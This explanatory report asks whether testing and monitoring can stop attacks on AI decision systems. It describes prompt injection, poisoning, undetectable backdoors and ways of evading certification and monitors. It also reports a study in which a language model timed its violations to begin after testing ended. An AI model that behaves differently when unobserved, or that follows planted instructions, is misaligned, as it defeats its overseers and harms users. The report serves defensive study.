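# Can continuous evaluation, regular testing and feedback loops prevent adversarial manipulation of AI decision systems?

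## The attacks, the defences and what "prevent" means

In an AI decision system, a model's output decides or strongly shapes what happens to a person, a transaction or a task. Such systems approve card payments, sort email, rank job applicants, help doctors read scans and carry out tasks for their users. Adversarial manipulation is deliberate action by an outsider to get the decision they want from such a system, which can bring them money or access. It differs from ordinary error because the outsider looks for the system's mistakes and reuses the ones that work.

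Researchers have studied the problem, under the name adversarial machine learning, for more than twenty years. In January 2004 the programmer John Graham-Cumming showed that one machine-learning spam filter could defeat another by learning which words to add to a message. Between 2012 and 2014 researchers also defeated more complex models that many had hoped would resist such attacks, including the deep neural networks then taking over image recognition.

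Developers often treat security as ongoing maintenance. They test the system before release, monitor it in use, retest it at intervals and use what they learn to correct it. How well this works depends on the kind of attack and on how "prevention" is defined.

### Attacks on a payment model

A bank might use a model to approve or block payments. The model gives each payment a risk score, and the bank blocks any payment that scores 70 or more. A real model would weigh far more features, but this example uses four: 30 points for a payee the customer has never paid before, 30 for an unfamiliar device, 25 for an amount above €1,000 and 15 for a payment at night.

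A thief with a customer's password tries to send €3,000 to a new account, from the thief's own laptop, at three in the morning. The payment scores 100 and the bank blocks it. The thief then sends four payments of €750 in the afternoon. Each scores 60, and the whole €3,000 leaves the account. This is called evasion, which means shaping an input so that a trained model misjudges it. The thief needs a payment that still delivers the money but scores below 70, and can look for one by sending small payments and noting which go through. A thief who has a copy of the model, or has trained a good imitation, can calculate which change lowers the score fastest, make that change, and repeat.

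Poisoning means corrupting the data or feedback from which a model learns. Suppose the bank retrains its model every month on past payments. It labels a payment fraudulent if the customer disputes it, and honest if sixty days pass without a dispute. A gang can open a few dozen accounts and send money between them in the pattern it plans to use later for a theft. The gang controls both ends of these payments, so nobody disputes them and the bank labels them honest. The next version of the model may then give the pattern a lower fraud score. Poisoning can also teach the model to block honest customers.

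A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger, and poisoning is one way to plant it. If the gang's practice payments all carry the same odd payment reference but otherwise look risky, the model can learn that this reference means "honest". It performs as before on every other payment, so a test on ordinary payments doesn't reveal the backdoor. A tester would have to try the reference to find it, and only the gang knows the reference. The bank can also buy or download an already trained component that contains a backdoor, in which case it never had the poisoned data to inspect.

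Attackers can also poison a system through the channels that its owner built to correct it. For example, a bank may text a customer to ask whether a payment was genuine. A thief who controls the phone can answer yes, and the bank then records a theft as an honest payment. A group of fake customers can also dispute real purchases from an honest shop until the bank's model starts to block the shop. Even when nobody is cheating, the model's past decisions shape the data it later learns from, because the bank usually finds out whether a payment was fraudulent only if it lets the payment through. A blocked payment produces no dispute.

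Language models have introduced another kind of attack, called prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in material the model reads so that it serves the attacker instead of its user. Suppose an assistant can read a user's email, reply, forward messages and pay invoices. An attacker sends the user an email with a hidden instruction, in white text on a white background, to forward the last three bank statements to an outside address. The assistant receives the user's request and the email as one stream of text and has no fully reliable way to tell which parts are instructions to follow, so it may forward the statements. Someone who evades the bank's model gains one wrong approval, but a successful prompt injection can let the attacker do whatever the assistant can do. If that includes making payments, the stolen money leaves from the customer's usual device during a normal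 login, and the bank's model may have little evidence of fraud.

### The defensive cycle

The bank's defence starts before training, when staff check where the records came from, look for odd clusters (such as dozens of new accounts that pay only each other) and compare the automatic labels with a sample that investigators have checked by hand. This is the bank's best chance to stop poisoning, but it is not easy, because the gang's practice payments are real and the label "honest" is correct under the bank's own rule.

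Before release, testers attack the new version. They rerun a fixed test set, a collection of known attacks that stays the same for every version, to check whether an old weakness has returned. To find new weaknesses, the bank needs a red team, meaning people or programs that attack a system on its owner's behalf. How much the red team finds depends on how hard it tries. Some real thieves are adaptive attackers, who study the defence and change their methods in response, so a red team that tries only last year's tricks will overestimate how safe the system is.

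Post-deployment monitoring covers any measurement of the system once it is in use, whether continuous or periodic. The bank can immediately see the system's inputs (such as a sudden run of €750 payments to new payees) and its outputs (such as the share of payments the model blocks). Most of the ground truth, meaning the correct answers against which the bank can check decisions, comes from disputes, which come later, sometimes weeks later. Monitoring also has to cope with drift, which is change over time in the data a system receives, or in the link between that data and the right answer. For example, customers buy unusual things from unfamiliar shops every December. A monitor that reacts to everything unusual will also react to these purchases, and a thief can wait until December so that fraudulent payments blend in with them.

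The bank also retests the system periodically, even if no alarm has sounded. The model may have changed since its release, and the thieves' methods almost certainly have, so the retest should combine the fixed test set with attacks devised since then.

When an alarm sounds or a test fails, an analyst has to work out whether the cause is an attack, drift or a plain fault, how long it has been going on and which payments it affected. The quick remedies are to freeze accounts, add a blocking rule or lower the threshold. Slower ones include removing suspect records and retraining, restoring an earlier version of the model, and adversarial training, which means training a model on attacks that have worked against it so that it resists them.

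The right correction depends on the attack. Training on the thief's four €750 payments may well close that gap, but retraining on poisoned records reproduces the fault. Every round of retraining also takes in new data that the gang could have poisoned, so the bank again depends on its data checks. Retraining every week instead of every month may shorten the life of an evasion trick, but it also gives poisoners four times as many opportunities.

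### Four meanings of "prevent"

When a company states that its testing and monitoring "prevent" manipulation, it could mean any of four things.

In its strongest sense, "prevent" means that the attack cannot succeed. Suppose the bank's payment software refuses all transfers to a payee the customer added in the past 24 hours, whatever the model's score. If the rule has no gaps, an attacker cannot move money to a new payee during that period, even with a payment crafted to get a safe score from the model. Guarantees like this usually come from the system's design and from limits on what the model may decide. Testing can support such a guarantee, but finding no successful attack does not prove that none exists.

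A weaker claim is that the bank catches the attack before it does harm. The thief's payment gets past the model, a monitor flags it, and an analyst stops it before the money moves. This is as good for the customer as the first outcome, but it requires the monitor to flag the payment and someone to act in time.

Often the bank catches the attack only after the first victims have lost money. It finds the pattern in their disputes and closes the gap. If a gang steals €20,000 a day, a bank that needs thirty days to respond loses €600,000, and one that needs three days loses €60,000. Responding faster is valuable because it shortens the attack, but it doesn't prevent it.

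Finally, the attack may cost more than it earns, so that sensible thieves stop trying. An attempt is profitable on average when the chance of success multiplied by the gain is greater than the cost. Say that a stolen login costs €20 and a successful payment brings in €500. If the bank stops 95% of attempts, the thief takes €25 per attempt on average and makes a profit of €5. If it stops 97%, the average take falls to €15 and the thief loses €5. If the price of a stolen login then drops to €10, the attack is profitable again. This kind of protection does nothing against an attacker who wants something other than money, or who needs to succeed only once. If each attempt independently has a 5% chance of success, the chance that at least one of fourteen succeeds is just over 50%.

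A method can do well on one meaning of "prevent" and poorly on another, so the evidence on continuous evaluation has to be judged against all four. For example, frequent monitoring may cut a month of losses to three days, while every new attack can still work once.

### Why rare attacks produce so many false alarms

To stop an attack before it does harm, a monitor has to pick it out from a much larger number of honest inputs, so most of its alarms can be false even when its error rates are low. Suppose that 1 payment in 10,000 is an attack, and that a monitor catches 95% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of honest payments. Out of a million payments, 100 are attacks and 999,900 are honest. The monitor catches 95 of the attacks but also flags 9,999 honest payments, so just under 1% of its alarms are genuine.

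If the bank handles a million payments a day and an analyst needs five minutes per alarm, checking every alarm takes about 840 hours a day, or more than a hundred full-time staff, to find 95 attacks. The bank could instead block every flagged payment automatically, but it would then turn away almost 10,000 honest payments a day.

Even if the monitor caught every attack, there would still be about 100 false alarms for each real one. Lowering the rate of false flags would help far more. If the monitor wrongly flagged 0.1% of honest payments instead of 1%, there would be about 10 or 11 false alarms for each real one, and at 0.01% there would be about one. The share of payments that are attacks matters just as much. In practical security work, malicious items can make up from 0.01% to 2% of the data, so the example is at the low end. At 2%, a monitor that wrongly flagged 1% of honest payments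 would produce roughly one false alarm for every two real ones.

Banks can also run a second check on the payments the first one flags. If it has the same error rates and makes its mistakes independently, both checks will flag about 90 attacks and 100 honest payments, which is a manageable number. But about 10 attacks in 100 will now get through instead of 5. Assuming independence is also optimistic, because a payment that one check flags as strange will often be flagged by the other.

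The 95% depends on the particular set of attacks as well as the monitor, although all of these figures treat it as fixed. An adaptive attacker will look for attacks among the 5% that the monitor misses and send more of those.

### Who asks for continuous evaluation

In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) advises developers to monitor and update their systems continuously. NIST's *New Report* of March 2026 lists security as one of six kinds of monitoring for AI systems in use. The European Union's AI Act, a 2024 regulation, makes monitoring a legal duty. It sorts AI systems by risk and places detailed requirements on those it classes as high-risk. Most of the duties discussed here fall on the provider, roughly the organisation that develops the system and puts it on the market or into service.

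The European Commission's *Article 15*, an online copy of the legal provision, requires high-risk systems to be resilient against attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance. The technical measures must include, where appropriate, ways to "prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for" attacks. The provision names poisoning of training data or pre-trained components, inputs designed to make a model err, attacks on confidentiality and flaws in the model. It does not name prompt injection, although a planted instruction arguably counts as an input designed to make a model err.

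The wording separates prevention from detection and response, so the law also covers attacks that providers cannot prevent. Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of robustness and cybersecurity but sets no number for it. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, identify legal challenges and shortcomings in these provisions.

Article 15 also covers feedback loops, but in a narrower sense than in the defensive cycle. If a system keeps learning after release, its developers must eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk that biased outputs influence its later inputs. The bank whose model learns only from the payments it approved faces this risk. A gang's false disputes fit better under the rule on data poisoning.

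The European Commission's *Article 72* requires providers of high-risk AI systems to run a post-market monitoring system that actively and systematically collects, documents and analyses data on the AI systems' performance throughout their lifetime. Providers must be able to use this data to judge whether their systems still comply with the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, including Article 15. The monitoring must be proportionate to the risks. Article 72 sets no interval for re-testing and does not mention red teams. Providers must also write a monitoring plan, for which the Commission has to issue guidance and a template by 2 September 2027. The template will be voluntary because the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, removed the Commission's power to impose a harmonised one.

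The same amendment postponed the main requirements, which were due to apply from 2 August 2026. Article 15 will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety law already regulates, such as medical devices. The postponement covers Chapter III, while the monitoring duty in Article 72 falls under Chapter IX, so that duty has formally applied since August 2026. It seems to have little practical effect yet, because the rules that classify systems as high-risk, and the requirements that providers would monitor against, are among those postponed. Systems already on the market when Chapter III takes effect are exempt from the Act's high-risk duties unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

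Late technical standards were one reason for the delay. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, records that the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one harmonised standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, and were still developing the rest.

The bank's payment model probably falls outside all of this. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex III* lists AI that evaluates a person's creditworthiness as high-risk, but makes an exception for AI that detects financial fraud. A legal commentary on Mondaq reads the exception as covering systems whose main intended purpose is fraud detection. Some fraud detection is still high-risk. The European Commission's *Essential Services* gives the example of a tool that flags possible fraud in applications for public benefits, which the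 Commission treats as high-risk because a flag can delay or block someone's support. A bank could therefore owe the full set of duties for its loan-scoring model but none of them for its payment model, even though thieves attack the payment model every day.

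## Proofs about what testing cannot find

Finding one working attack proves that the system is vulnerable. Testers learn less from finding none, and how much they learn depends on how they chose the tests.

### What a clean run of random tests proves

Suppose the bank picks n payments at random from its ordinary traffic, checks the model's decision on each one and finds no errors. If the model's true error rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives roughly 3/n, so the bank can say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 3/n. After 10,000 tests with no errors, the upper limit is 0.03%, which still allows up to 300 mistakes a day at a bank that handles a million payments a day.

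Rare failures are hard to find with random tests. If one payment in a million contains a backdoor's trigger, a random sample of 10,000 payments has only about a 1% chance of including one that does. The bank would need to test about three million payments for a 95% chance. At five minutes per payment, an investigator would need 250,000 hours to check them all.

The 3/n limit also holds only for payments drawn in the same way as the tests, but thieves choose which payments to send. Even ten million clean tests on ordinary payments would not show how the system handles the gang's odd payment reference if no honest payment contains it. Testing every day increases n, but the extra payments come from the same ordinary traffic.

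A red team avoids part of this problem by searching for attacks, but the 3/n rule doesn't apply to its results. If 1,000 red-team attacks all fail, the bank can't conclude that fewer than 0.3% of real attacks will succeed, because real thieves don't pick their attacks at random from the red team's list.

### Vassilev's argument about guardrails

Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at NIST, argues in *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (IEEE Security & Privacy, 2026) that no finite set of guardrails for a language model is robust against every adversarial prompt. A prompt is the text that someone gives the model, and guardrails are the rules, filters and monitoring that developers use to stop it from acting on forbidden prompts. If the argument is right, developers cannot close every gap in a language model by searching for more gaps and adding rules, as the bank might hope to do.

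The preprint by Vassilev (2025) contains the full proof, which adapts Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem. Gödel showed in 1931 that any consistent, finite set of rules strong enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. Vassilev uses Gregory Chaitin's 1974 version, which concerns the length of computer programs.

The proof starts with a policy that blocks some prompts. The policy must block infinitely many, because adding a harmless sentence about the weather to the front of a blocked prompt gives a longer prompt that is also blocked. The proof then introduces a checker, a program that accepts a statement only if it receives a valid proof of it. The proof uses the statement "every program that prints x is longer than n", where n is a large number and x is a blocked prompt. This statement is true of infinitely many blocked prompts, because only finitely many programs have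 length n or less, and each prints at most one prompt.

Suppose the checker could verify this statement for at least one of them. Then a program could work through all blocked prompts and all possible proofs, shortest first, until the checker accepts a proof, and print the prompt that the proof is about. The program must contain n, but n takes few bits to write down (a million takes 20), and the rest of the code has a fixed length. For a large enough n, the whole program is shorter than n bits. It has then printed a prompt that no program of its length can print, which is a contradiction. The phrase "the smallest whole number not definable in under eleven words" produces the same kind of contradiction, because it defines that number in ten words. So the checker can never verify the statement for any blocked prompt, even though it is true of infinitely many.

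Vassilev concludes from this that some adversarial prompts will evade any policy, but that doesn't follow from the proof as it stands. The checker can't verify how long a program must be to print the prompt, whereas a guardrail has to determine whether the prompt is harmful. Every prompt x in the proof is also one that the policy already blocks. The theorem holds even for a guardrail that refuses everything, although no attack gets through it. Such a guardrail is useless, so a more informative theorem would have to require that the guardrail lets honest requests through, which Vassilev's does not.

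Real models accept prompts only up to a fixed length, so the number of possible prompts is finite. Vassilev gives a second version of the theorem for this case, and it has the same gap. In principle, a finite list could label every possible prompt correctly, but as Vassilev also points out, nobody has the resources to go through them all.

The conclusion may well still be true. Vassilev's better evidence for it is the ambiguity of language. A request to explain how people break the encryption that banks use could come from a historian, a student of cryptography or a thief, and it may be impossible to tell which from the words alone. Attackers can also hide a request in a poem or a role-play, or build up to it over a long conversation. A finite set of rules is unlikely to anticipate every such disguise.

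### Filters that are weaker than the model

*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves a narrower result that does require the guardrail to be useful. The guardrail is a filter that reads each prompt before the model does. It must accept innocent prompts with high probability, so it cannot refuse everything, and it must run much faster than the model.

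Their attack uses a time-lock puzzle, a cryptographic puzzle that is quick to make but slow to solve, however many computers work on it. The attacker puts a harmful instruction inside a puzzle and encodes the puzzle in the word choices of an innocent-looking prompt. The model runs long enough to solve the puzzle and follow the instruction, but the filter doesn't, and it can't distinguish the prompt from an innocent one without solving the puzzle. If the attacker and the model share a secret key, the attack defeats every efficient filter, including filters slower than the model. Ball and colleagues prove a similar result for filters that check the model's output.

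These results show that for some models, no such filter works. They don't show that the bank's email assistant is one of those models. Ball and colleagues accept that the model they construct may behave in a contrived way, but reply that contrived weaknesses have led to real thefts. In 2016 attackers stole more than $60 million from contracts on the Ethereum blockchain through a flaw that had once looked like a theoretical edge case. That is a good reason not to promise that a filter will catch everything, but it is little evidence of how many attacks an ordinary filter will miss.

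### Making attacks too expensive

Even if a successful attack exists, it may be very hard to find. Vassilev's proof gives attackers no method for finding one, and his practical advice depends on this. In that advice, which NIST published in June 2026, he argues against treating security as something a developer can finish once. He advises developers to keep red teams constantly searching for new adversarial prompts, to update the guardrails against what they find, and to limit the damage and recover quickly when an attack succeeds. The aim is to make a new attack require more resources than attackers have.

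The fourth meaning of "prevent" is to make attacks unprofitable. Suppose that finding a prompt that defeats the bank's assistant costs €50,000 in skilled work, and that the bank fixes the weakness after the attacker has stolen €20,000. The attacker loses €30,000. But if the same prompt works at ten banks that each lose €20,000, the attacker makes €150,000. Vassilev warns that attackers who find a weakness in one company's system often soon use it against other companies, so each bank's safety depends partly on how quickly the others respond.

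The proof doesn't show that red teams and updates can make attacks difficult enough. Vassilev notes that finding and exploiting unknown flaws in conventional software has often taken the resources of a state. Language models may be easier to attack, because they take ordinary language as input and a request can be disguised in so many ways. Only measurement can settle whether constant updating makes up for this.

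### Backdoors that no test can detect

The results on backdoors are more precise. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that pays an outside company to train a model for loan decisions. The model does well when the bank checks its accuracy on applications it kept back. But the company has built in a backdoor that lets it guarantee approval of any application by making a tiny change, for example to the last digits of the requested amount. It then sells this service to applicants.

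The first construction uses digital signatures. The owner of a secret key can sign a message, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. Without the secret key, nobody can feasibly produce a valid signature on a new message, even after seeing many signed ones. The company adds a check to the model that treats part of each application as a possible signature. If the signature is valid, the check overrides the model's decision. Otherwise the model behaves exactly as it did before.

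What "undetectable" means here depends on the tester's access. A tester with query access can submit any applications and see the decisions, but can't look inside the model. The backdoor is undetectable in this setting because no efficient program can find even one application on which the altered model and the original disagree. Finding one would require forging a signature. If a random guess had a 1 in 2^128 chance of being a valid signature, random testing would need about 10^39 attempts for a 95% chance of finding one. A clever red team does no better in practice, because a shortcut would break the signature scheme. The proof assumes only that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Much of modern cryptography relies on the same assumption.

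Retraining may not remove a backdoor either. Goldwasser and colleagues show how to rebuild any neural network, with one extra layer, so that further training by gradient descent, the standard method, leaves it unchanged. A bank that retrained such a model every month would keep any backdoor in it, but would probably notice that the retraining had no effect.

With full access, the tester sees the model's structure, all its weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) and the training data. *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) explains that undetectability is a stronger guarantee in this setting, because the tester can still run every query and also inspect the model. The signature backdoor doesn't provide this guarantee, because its designers didn't try to hide the signature check.

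The second construction does, but only for simple networks with one hidden layer. In one type, the first layer's weights are random numbers that training never changes. The malicious company runs the agreed training program on the agreed data and changes only how the random numbers are drawn, so that they contain a secret pattern. Adding the secret key to an application reverses the sign of every value the first layer outputs, which reverses the decision. "Undetectable" now means that no efficient program can distinguish this model from an honestly trained one. The proof assumes that certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions, are hard to solve. A version for another type of network relies on a different assumption.

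A recent attack on lattice problems doesn't appear to undermine the 2022 proof. Anthropic published the attack, found with its AI, on 30 November 2026. It applies to a family of lattice problems behind two new encryption standards. Thoughtworks' *Anthropic's cryptography papers* explains that the attack targets lattices with a special structure and needs a quantum computer far beyond anything that exists. The proof relies on lattice problems without that structure. Still, according to ACS's *Did Anthropic's AI really just break data encryption?*, Anthropic said the result lowered its long-term confidence in structured lattices. The signature backdoor is less exposed to such advances because it works with almost any signature scheme.

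In *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) identify a more immediate weakness in the lattice construction. Someone without the secret key can efficiently create stronger attacks on the model than the key's owner can. Outsiders can therefore manipulate the model without the backdoor that the company hid in it.

Their own construction gives the trainer a real advantage and works for some networks with many layers. The first layer must compress the input using fixed random numbers, and the later layers must not greatly magnify or shrink differences. The trainer picks a secret pattern and chooses random numbers that almost cancel it out. Adding the pattern to any input barely changes the output, so the trainer can make two very different inputs produce almost the same result. In a system that compares photographs, this could cause a false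 match. Honest models of this kind contain such patterns too, but nobody can find them efficiently. Even a tester with full access and unlimited computing power would have only a slight chance of telling a backdoored model from an honest one, and the chance shrinks as the first layer compresses more. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) extends the 2022 approach to pre-trained image classifiers with many layers.

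All these constructions require an attacker who controls the training or the finished model. An attacker who can only poison data has less power. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers trigger rules that enter a model only through the labels on poisoned examples. A defender with full access to the model and as many labelled examples as the attacker used can reconstruct the rule. The training process learned the rule from examples like these, so the defender can repeat that process. A rule that is too hard to learn from examples can't enter the model this way.

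Kaneko tested this on four language models, using lists of sixteen numbers. When the trigger depended on the number in one secret position, the attacker's models were 86% to 94% accurate at recognising it, and the defender's reconstructions were 85% to 93% accurate. When it depended on a secret combination of all sixteen numbers, both sides did no better than guessing. The result helps a bank that has already collected many examples of triggered payments. Before the gang's first theft, the bank may have none, and the proof doesn't help it find out whether a backdoor exists.

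### Removing a backdoor without detecting it

A bank that can't detect a backdoor may still be able to remove it. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) compares this to washing hands, which removes germs even if no one can see them.

The method builds on an old idea for correcting faulty programs. Suppose a program adds and subtracts numbers on a scale that wraps round after 99, and gives wrong answers for a random 15% of inputs. To add 7 and 5, the user picks a random number, say 40, and has the program compute 7 + 40 and 5 − 40, which should give 47 and 65. The user then has it add those two results, which should give 12. All three answers are correct about 61% of the time. Repeating this with new random numbers and taking the most common result makes an error very unlikely, and the user never has to find out which inputs the program gets wrong.

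The bank could do something similar if the correct risk score were close to a linear function, in which each feature of a payment adds to the score in proportion to its size. To score a suspicious payment, the bank would pick two random payments that lie on a straight line with it, have the model score those two, and extend the line through their scores to the suspicious payment. The attacker didn't choose the random payments, so the backdoor is unlikely to affect their scores. The bank would repeat this several times and take the median result.

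The method requires the model to be accurate on average, which the bank can check with random tests. It makes no other assumption about the model, so it works even against a backdoor that nobody can detect. But the proofs only cover cases where the correct answers are close to a linear function, a polynomial or one of a class of functions that includes shallow decision trees, and where inputs follow a known, even distribution. There is no obvious reason to expect fraud data to meet these conditions. Errors can also grow, and in the basic version they can grow in proportion to the number of features. Goldwasser and colleagues describe their results as preliminary evidence that such techniques might one day work on real models.

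The 2022 paper had already suggested a simpler remedy, averaging the model's answers over several copies of the input with random noise added to each. This works if the noise is larger than the change that activates the backdoor, but a malicious trainer who knows how much noise the bank will add can design a backdoor that needs a larger change. The paper also suggests preventing the problem during training by having the bank supply the random numbers and require a cryptographic proof that the company used them correctly. Producing the proof takes considerably more work than the training itself, and this method doesn't solve the problem if the bank also depends on the company to design the training.

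Another option is to monitor each input as it arrives. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) study this as a game in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*. The attacker receives a random input as the trigger and alters the model so that it gives a different answer on that input and almost nowhere else. The defender has full access to the model and must distinguish the trigger from an ordinary input. If the model belongs to a class that is efficiently learnable from examples, the defender can detect the trigger by using random samples to learn what the answer should be and comparing that with the model's answer. For a class as broad as general computer circuits, no efficient defence exists under certain cryptographic assumptions. The random trigger favours the defender, because an attacker who could choose the trigger could hide it much more easily.

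*Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (2026) presents a way to remove backdoors from language models, but it works only after the defender has identified the trigger and how the attacker inserts it. The method could help a bank clean up after an attack, but it could not protect the bank from an unknown backdoor.

### What the proofs leave open

The proofs limit what a developer can guarantee, but they don't show how often attacks succeed. Two assistants might each have a prompt that defeats them, but if attackers need ten tries to find the first prompt and ten million to find the second, the second assistant is much harder to attack in practice. Similarly, the backdoor proofs assume a malicious trainer but don't show how common such trainers are.

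The proofs also concern only tests of the model and its inputs, and the bank has other sources of information. An applicant who uses an undetectable backdoor to get a loan may still fail to repay it. If enough of these loans go bad, the bank can investigate what the borrowers had in common, even though no test of the model would have revealed the backdoor.

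## One-time certification compared with monitoring that continues

A bank that tests its payment model only once, before approval, doesn't know how the model behaves afterwards. The test cannot detect an attacker who waits until after approval to act. In *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries*, Inderjeet Singh (2026) works out how much damage such an attacker can do and how far continued monitoring can limit it.

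### The attacker who waits

Singh calls the approval a certificate. The tester watches the system make decisions, counts the bad ones and issues the certificate once the evidence is good enough. The damage depends on four quantities. H is the number of decisions the system makes after certification, all of them unchecked. The rate of bad decisions is v during an attack and p without one. γ (gamma) is the chance that a clean system fails certification. It has to be well below 1, because a test that fails every system is useless.

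The attacker stays inactive until the tester issues the certificate. The tester therefore sees exactly what a clean system would show, and the system passes with probability 1 − γ. Once the attack starts, each unchecked decision goes wrong with probability v instead of p, so H decisions include H(v − p) extra bad ones on average. If the system fails the test, it never goes into use and the attacker gains nothing. The expected number of extra bad decisions is therefore H(v − p)(1 − γ). If γ is only an upper limit on the failure rate of clean systems, the expected number is at least this large.

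Suppose a certification test passes at least 95% of clean systems. If a payment model makes 1,000 decisions after certification and an attack raises the share of bad ones from 1% to 30%, the bank should expect at least 1,000 × 0.29 × 0.95 = 275.5 extra bad decisions.

The formula does not include the size of the test. More clean tests lower the 3/n rule's upper bound on the error rate, but that bound applies only to the period when the attacker was inactive. Choosing the tests in secret or adapting them along the way doesn't help either, because the attacker only needs to know when the bank has finished testing.

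A stricter test can reduce the damage, but it also fails more clean systems. If the bank were willing to reject half of its clean models, the expected excess would drop from 275 to 145. Greater precision also requires many more trials. In one of Singh's settings, a simulated robot task in which the event of interest happens 45% of the time anyway, ruling out a rate one percentage point higher would take about 23,000 trials on average, while the experiment had a budget of 40 trials. Certifying later helps if the system will be retired on a fixed date, because fewer unchecked decisions remain, but it makes no difference if the certificate always permits the same number of decisions.

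### When the result applies

The result holds only if the attacker sees the certificate, the tester can't withdraw it, and nobody checks anything afterwards. The attacker must also keep access to the system and, while inactive, leave no trace in anything the tester observes. For example, matching the normal error rate isn't enough if the tester also reads login records.

Many outsiders meet that last condition without effort. A thief who first tries to evade the payment model a month after its release could not have left a trace before then. The condition is harder to meet for someone who has already altered the model, because a tester inspecting the model might find the alteration, unless it is an undetectable backdoor.

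Hiding the certificate may not help much. Singh had a language model decide when to attack, and before each task gave it only a hint, right 80% of the time, about whether testing was still going on. On average, the model put the chance that testing had ended at 7% while testing continued and at 74% afterwards. With random hints, which were right half the time, the figures were 14% and 49%. The 80% hints led to an average of 2.07 violations in the eight unchecked tasks, compared with 1.41 for random hints. Some outcomes were missing, and if all of them went against the finding, the difference could be due to chance. But the difference was larger in the last 46 of the 96 sets of runs, which had no missing outcomes.

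### Attacks after certification

Singh measured the damage directly using the banking tasks in AgentDojo, a test environment in which a language model does everyday jobs with simulated tools. A violation meant transferring money to the attacker or changing the user's password. The agent ran on GPT-4.1 mini, a small model from 2025.

In each of 48 runs, the agent completed between 9 and 16 tasks without an attack and was certified. Singh then split each run into two copies, gave both the same four further tasks, and attacked one copy chosen at random. The attacked copies committed 96 violations in 192 tasks. The unattacked copies committed none in 191 tasks, and one more task timed out. Counting the timeout as a violation, to be cautious, the attack caused 1.98 extra violations per four tasks, with a 95% interval of 1.67 to 2.29.

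The formula gives almost the same number, two extra violations in four tasks, when v is 0.5, p is near zero and every run is certified. This confirms that a working agent can pass its test and then fail half its tasks, but the value of v is specific to this agent and this attack. An agent that resisted 99 attacks in 100 would pass the same test and have 0.04 extra violations in four tasks.

Singh found the same pattern in a simulation of two robots working together, where the bad event was a plan that brought them too close. The system received its certificate after three clean trials, and 34 of the next 36 valid trials ended in the bad event. Without an attack, the rate had been 9 in 40. The test was lenient, designed only to rule out a bad-event rate of 88%. A stricter test would have delayed the certificate, but the attacker could have waited until it was issued.

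Singh set the attack schedule in these two experiments. In other runs, a language model chose when to attack after being told the certification rule and that nobody would inspect later trials. In one run, it left the system alone for the first 16 trials and attacked all of the remaining 24, reasoning that the certificate must already have been issued. It made arithmetic mistakes in several runs and sometimes failed to account for certificates being permanent. Another model, Claude Fable 5.1, refused to take part.

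### How a monitor can check every decision

A bank can keep checking an AI system after certification and stop it if it goes wrong. But if the bank repeats an ordinary statistical test every day, it will eventually stop a clean system by chance. If each day's test has a 1% chance of a false alarm, and the days are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 97%.

Sequential monitoring avoids this by keeping a single running score. Suppose 1% of decisions are normally bad and the bank is worried about an attack that would raise this to 30%. The score starts at 1. A bad decision is 30 times as likely under the attack as without it, so each bad decision multiplies the score by 30. A good decision is less likely under the attack (70% against 99%), so each good one multiplies the score by about 0.71. The bank stops the system if the score ever reaches 100, and two bad decisions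 among the first eight are enough for that to happen.

On a clean system, the score does not rise on average, because 0.01 × 30 + 0.99 × 0.707 ≈ 1. It behaves like the money of a gambler who starts with €1 and bets at fair odds. By Ville's inequality, the gambler's chance of reaching €100 is at most 1%, however long the game lasts. In general, a threshold of 1/α keeps the chance of a false alarm over the whole run at or below α. *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (2026) applies the same threshold to the safety of automatic control systems. The guarantee also holds when testers choose each test based on earlier results and stop whenever they like, much as red teams do. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) uses this property to audit AI models.

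The guarantee holds only if the normal error rate really is 1%. If Christmas shopping pushes that rate to 2% every December, the odds are no longer fair and the 1% limit on false alarms no longer holds. The bank could set the reference rate at 2% all year, but an attacker could then add ten bad decisions per 1,000 in the other eleven months without exceeding it. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) points to newer methods that detect only changes that worsen a system's performance, so that harmless changes in the data don't set off a costly response.

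Real data can badly violate the assumption. *When the Martingale Never Stops Firing* (2026) replayed sequential detectors on real streams of forecasts, and the detectors raised an alarm in all 135 runs at every threshold tried. In the system it studied, the automatic response to these alarms caused the harm, while a separate component produced the benefit. It recommends counting how often a monitor fires on clean data before relying on the guarantee. A bank would need to do this before setting its payment model to shut down at every alarm.

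### Why several rates work better than one

A score built to detect a 30% attack can miss a slower one. An attacker who keeps bad decisions at 5% still causes 40 extra bad decisions per 1,000. Each bad decision multiplies the score by 30, but the about 19 good decisions before the next bad one together divide it by more than 700. The score therefore falls towards zero, and the alarm will probably never sound.

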